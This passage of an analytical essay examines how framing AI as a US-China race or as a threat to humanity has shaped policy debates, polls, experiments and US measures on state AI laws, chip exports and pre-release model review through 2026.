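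Futerman also complains that Aschenbrenner barely considers a pause. Aschenbrenner dismisses pausing as "clearly not the way", uses that to support a national project, and then cites national security as a reason not to pause. Futerman thinks a moratorium may be more achievable than action on climate change, because it would affect far fewer people and because leading AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger. He adds that if superintelligence requires an enormous state programme, governments could delay it by not funding one. This last point is weak if private companies can fund the work themselves, as American companies largely have so far.

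The main question is whether a country with a lead would be more likely to act cautiously than rivals trying to keep an agreement. The Manhattan Project is evidence against trusting the leading country. But Sears's atomic case gives as little reason to trust agreements, since the great powers never accepted international control. Futerman's argument also depends on Aschenbrenner's essay having influence. If the distribution of power decides these matters, the essay makes little difference. Futerman replies that expert groups have shaped such debates before, for better and worse. Scientists helped make the ozone hole a common concern, while the physicist Edward Teller helped persuade officials that the Soviets had capabilities they did not have.

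### Where national security protects everyone

Futerman treats the nation and humanity as competing referent objects. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less sure that they compete. A government that fears AI will help terrorists make biological weapons could require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. It would be acting for its own citizens, but people elsewhere would be safer too. Even a measure aimed at a rival can also protect people elsewhere. If American companies guard their models against Chinese theft, criminals will also find them harder to steal.

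They cite biological weapons as a precedent. The United States ended its own programme to make adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons, and the international convention came afterwards. The precedent is limited because the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme.

They conclude that the referent object matters less than the supposed source of the danger and the measures that follow. If governments fear what AI itself could do, national measures may lead to cooperation. If they mainly fear that a rival will get powerful AI first, they will cut corners, and one government might even attack another's data centres. This distinction seems a better guide than counting mentions of "humanity", and it is compatible with Sears's explanation, which also depends on whether states fear the danger or the rival more.

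Someone can also argue against an AI race on grounds of national interest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that both China and the United States have "a vital interest in averting" a race to superintelligence. It quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race, and warns that China may feel compelled to join one if the story becomes widely accepted.

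A shared interest may still not be enough. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes national security and the survival of humanity as distinct but often intertwined, because a collapse of civilization would destroy nations too. Yet the nuclear powers have kept their weapons. Lewis-Jones attributes this partly to ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of its own identity. A country that sees itself as a nuclear power would give up part of that identity by disarming. If leadership in AI became part of a country's identity in the same way, its government might hold on to that leadership even after accepting that the race endangered its own people. Lewis-Jones proposes better relations between the great powers and a move towards "common security", a phrase that Chinese diplomats also favour.

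### Who speaks for humanity

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to an article in which Sears proposed a security policy for the survival of humankind. They doubt that making humanity the referent object is as safe as it sounds. Someone would have to decide what humanity's interests are, and Hobson and Corry expect the states and experts who already have the most power to do it. They warn that the result could be rule by "a global security elite", and point out that people have often used the words "humanity" and "civilization" to justify violence.

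They also worry about combining security with risk. A government can say when a threat has passed, but there is always another risk to guard against. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considers worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from developing a catastrophic technology. This complicates Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's preference for risk-based language, which they concede can make insecurity seem permanent.

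Hobson and Corry warn that appeals to humanity could extend someone's power over AI, but they give no case in which this has happened. One proposal that would test their warning is an agency with authority to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain level of capability. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think states would probably have to securitize AI before they accepted such a body, whereas Biden's requirement that developers report on their training and test results resembled ordinary regulation of medicines or aircraft. The agency might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also give whoever controlled it a great deal of power over everyone else's technology.

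## What talk of an AI race has changed in American politics

The strongest claim about AI race framing is that it leads governments to drop safety rules, which Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In his account, officials and companies describe AI as a contest that will decide national security, so any rule that slows American developers seems to help China. They treat regulation as a matter of national survival rather than a question with several reasonable answers, and the government puts it off until it has secured a lead.

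Abiri thinks the policy makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He doubts all three. On one popular ranking of chatbots, for example, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These doubts are reasons to think the policy unwise, but they don't show that fear of China led anyone to adopt it.

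Abiri's evidence about causes is mostly statements by officials and companies. When President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, the White House said its "onerous" requirements threatened American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Abiri also sees a narrower version of this pattern in China, which dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI but kept its security assessments and content controls. He concedes the evidence there is more circumstantial.

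The American record fits Abiri's account only in part. He says the race frame has dominated since 2022, yet Biden's October 2023 order imposed reporting requirements on developers. A new president also breaks no rule by revoking a predecessor's order. Abiri writes that the Regulation Sacrifice "persists because it serves powerful interests", which leaves open how much the fear contributes to it.

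### What voters accept

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "critical to U.S. national interest", 37% gave American leadership in AI a 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND's conclusion that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win overstates this result, because a person who answers 6 thinks leadership matters but may not want to give up much for it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats saying so.

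Other polls measure fear of AI itself. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* reported a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 80% of respondents were concerned about AI and 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities. People with those worries might well want more regulation. None of these questions mentioned an exceptional measure, so the answers cannot show that the public would accept one.

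Polls that force a choice come closer to showing what voters would give up to stay ahead of China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of the 2,702 voters surveyed that April preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In 2025 the same polling firm found majority support for keeping the American lead and slowing China down. When an AI Policy Institute (2025) poll asked how best to stay ahead of China, 45% chose export controls and security requirements, while 25% chose subsidies and lighter regulation. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, but its result agrees with Swartz's. Many voters accept that there is a rivalry but reject the sacrifice it is supposed to require.

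### Experiments with race messages

Few researchers have tested how race talk affects opinion by showing a race message to some randomly chosen people and not to others. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment, published in 2019, with 2,000 Americans in four groups. One group read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another read that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, and a third read a similar warning that appealed to common humanity. The control group read no article.

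The message about staying ahead of China barely changed opinions. Only the plain warning about war had a clear effect, cutting agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%. But everyone, including the control group, had first read that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured the added effect of a nationalist article on people who had just read about the race, which is probably smaller than the effect of hearing about the race at all. Another limitation is that the questions were about military spending and cooperation with China, neither of which involves suspending normal rules.

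A poll by America's New Majority Project found a larger shift. After respondents considered the danger of Chinese leadership in AI, support for developing AI as fast as possible rose from 19% to 33%. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50% but remained the more popular position. The pollsters asked the same people twice and had no control group, so some respondents may have changed their answer because they could tell from the prompt which answer was expected.

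Politicians may matter more than voters as an audience. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff 2024) describes an experiment that emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails emphasized technological competition and others ethics. Some told a story, such as one about growing competition with China or about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, while others gave expert information. The journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that stories raised engagement by 34% over a basic email about the organization, and expert information raised it by 28%. Legislators responded equally to competition and ethics. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, so the experiment shows that race talk gets attention, but no more than talk about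 wrongful arrests does.

### One phrase for opposite policies

Members of Congress invoke the AI race to argue for very different policies. Roll Call reported in April 2026 that Republicans had invoked it to call for lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal power for data centres. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, invoked it to demand tighter controls on chip exports. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, also spoke of "winning the AI arms race" when he backed a bill to track advanced chips.

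If talk of an AI race supports opposite policies, it cannot by itself explain which one wins. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the race story is "used to unlock" policies that should be judged separately. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that the phrase had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies were behind it. The claim of mortal danger has lost much of its urgency now that members of Congress repeat it at hearings on broadband permits and small businesses.

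One of Roll Call's examples does involve suspending rules. In January 2026, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said the country was in an AI arms race while promoting a bill on mineral refineries, which supply materials for chips. The bill would let the president waive certain environmental requirements. Even so, he was asking Congress to grant that power by an ordinary vote.

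### State AI laws

The longest campaign to turn race talk into policy has been the attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate defeated it in July, though the White House's AI Action Plan then endorsed a more limited version (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Republican leaders tried again that autumn and considered attaching the idea to the annual defence bill.

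Congress refused again, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by saying that AI leadership will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains." Like the Action Plan, it names a benefit of leading rather than a threat to survival. AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, says the order restricts federal funds, including broadband money, for states that do not comply with a proposed national framework.

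The audience mostly rejected the argument. Congress twice refused to block state AI laws, and DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) notes criticism from both parties and from governors. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, 57% of Americans opposed blocking state AI laws through a military spending bill and 19% supported it. The institute itself opposes blocking these laws, but the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found similar views, with only 16% of likely voters, and 20% of Republicans, in favor of barring states from regulating AI.

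Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether a candidate's position on AI regulation could lose them votes. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position. Republican-aligned voters nationally were roughly neutral about a candidate who wanted to limit state regulation of AI, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed such a candidate.

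Of the steps in this case, the executive order comes closest to breaking a normal rule, because the president used it to pursue what Congress had refused to enact. But the order followed a failure of persuasion rather than acceptance. Beijing's tighter control of AI seems to have followed a similar failure.

AI companies wanted one lenient federal standard in place of many state ones, and many Republicans dislike regulation anyway, so the campaign for a federal moratorium on state AI regulation would probably have started without any fear of China. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) attributes the campaign to "conservative ideology, cash, and China." Some conservatives rejected the argument about China. Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that having less oversight will not make China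 the winner, and that Americans need reasons to trust AI before they will use it.

### Chip exports

Chip controls are a better example of securitization. When the Commerce Department tightened them in December 2024, it named a specific danger, China's ability to make advanced semiconductors for military use. Both parties agreed that this was a danger. In the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 63% of voters supported a bill to make allies match American controls on chipmaking equipment. Lobbying by chipmakers cannot explain the controls, because they hurt powerful companies in the industry. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, expected new restrictions in 2025 to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

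Still, export controls are an established legal tool, and a government can restrict sales of military technology to a rival without believing that its own survival is at stake. The administration later allowed exports of some less advanced AI chips to China. Meeks complained that the administration was using the controls "as a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". If he is right, officials were treating the controls as ordinary policy, since a leader who believed these chips threatened the nation's existence would be unlikely to trade them for lower tariffs.

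The partial reversal does not prove that the fear was insincere. Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for technology policy, told Roll Call that one theory of how to compete is to stop China from developing the technology, and the other is to make China depend on American products. Supporters of the second theory can favour exports because of the rivalry, and chipmakers who want to sell have an obvious reason to promote it.

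### Control over new models

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result was licensing in practice.

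This is the most exceptional measure of the four cases. The government used powers meant for exports to take commercial products off the market without a new law. The measure also slowed an American company during the supposed race, which is the opposite of what Abiri's theory predicts.

It is harder to tell whether China was the reason. An export control implies concern about foreign access, but officials could have worried about criminals or terrorists as much as about China. The models' abilities had also become alarming. In April, Anthropic had restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos, to vetted partners because it could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. A government might want to inspect such a model even if it had no interest in an AI race.

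There is little sign of an audience either. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Anthropic complied with the order, but obeying does not show that it agreed. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 65% of voters preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. Voters might therefore have agreed to something similar, but the poll asked about a general policy, not an order to one company.

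### Chinese products and company security

Fear of Chinese spying has produced proposals for more surveillance and vetting. Krishnamoorthi's 2025 bill would restrict only federal agencies' use of Chinese AI models. In submissions to the White House that year, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed closer cooperation with the government on security, including access to classified intelligence about threats from foreign states. The companies had good commercial reasons to ask for this, since it would help protect their models from theft.

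Americans say they are worried about Chinese AI but do not always act that way. In a poll by ARI (2025), an advocacy group, 46% were very concerned that Chinese advances in AI could threaten national security. Yet RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both major American app stores after its release in January 2025. The people who downloaded it may not be those who were worried, but the warnings did not persuade everyone.

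bin Oslan (2025), in *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, asked 3,281 Americans about restrictions on liberty after they had read a warning about China. The warning covered spying and cyberattacks but not AI. Among people who read a non-partisan version, support for inspecting social media content averaged 4.73 on a seven-point scale. Support for letting the president ignore the Supreme Court on national security averaged 3.32, the lowest of the six measures. The one proposal that would clearly suspend constitutional rules was therefore the least popular. Because everyone read the warning, and only the political leaning of its source varied, the experiment cannot show whether the warning itself made people more willing to give up liberties.

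*US-China tech decoupling* reports an experiment in which reminding some Chinese internet users of the technological rivalry with the United States made them more willing to share personal data. Americans might react similarly, but Chinese users have different experiences of government and privacy.

### Lobbying, party and real competition

The proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in Congress, although its supporters constantly used the word "China" and had the backing of the White House and much of the industry. Its failure is a clear counterexample to a claim by Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

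That case doesn't show whether race talk, lobbying or party aims mattered most, because all of them favoured the same policy. Chip exports are more informative because Nvidia stood to gain from sales that the government restricted for years on security grounds, before partly relenting. This suggests that concern about China can outweigh company lobbying, at least over a specific military technology.

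The competition is also real, so speech was not necessarily responsible for these changes. A 2025 Gallup survey, described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), found that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, rising to 53% if another country was building them first. The question changed what rivals were doing, not how American politicians described it. Most people learn what rivals are doing from politicians and the press, so the two are difficult to separate in practice. But politicians who want to build such weapons may be able to win support just by reporting a rival's programme, without calling it a threat to survival.

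### The midterms and the calls to slow down

The 2026 election campaign suggests that the public had not accepted AI as a matter of national survival. Candidates of both parties talked instead about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills, which many voters blamed on data centres. These are strongly felt but ordinary political complaints.

The race argument was a weak answer to objections to new data centres. In a national survey from June, reported in Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026), 54% said new data centres were not worth the strain on local resources, while 29% considered them important for national security and competing with China. Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) tested nine arguments for data centres against one another. The promise of jobs won 65% of its comparisons, and the AI arms race won 40%. An earlier Rainey Center test found that the China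 argument was still somewhat persuasive and worked best alongside economic ones.

Industry groups also spent record amounts against state candidates who supported tougher AI rules, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few races. The result is therefore weak evidence of what voters think about China and AI, though it shows that a politician could win without accepting the race argument.

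Company leaders also changed their position. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, though he still opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

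David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors. That may be part of their motive, but companies that had used the race to argue against regulation were now asking for some. Their appeal is not simply a return to ordinary politics, because the power to forbid a company to train a model that might be catastrophic is unusual, and the danger that would justify it comes from AI itself.
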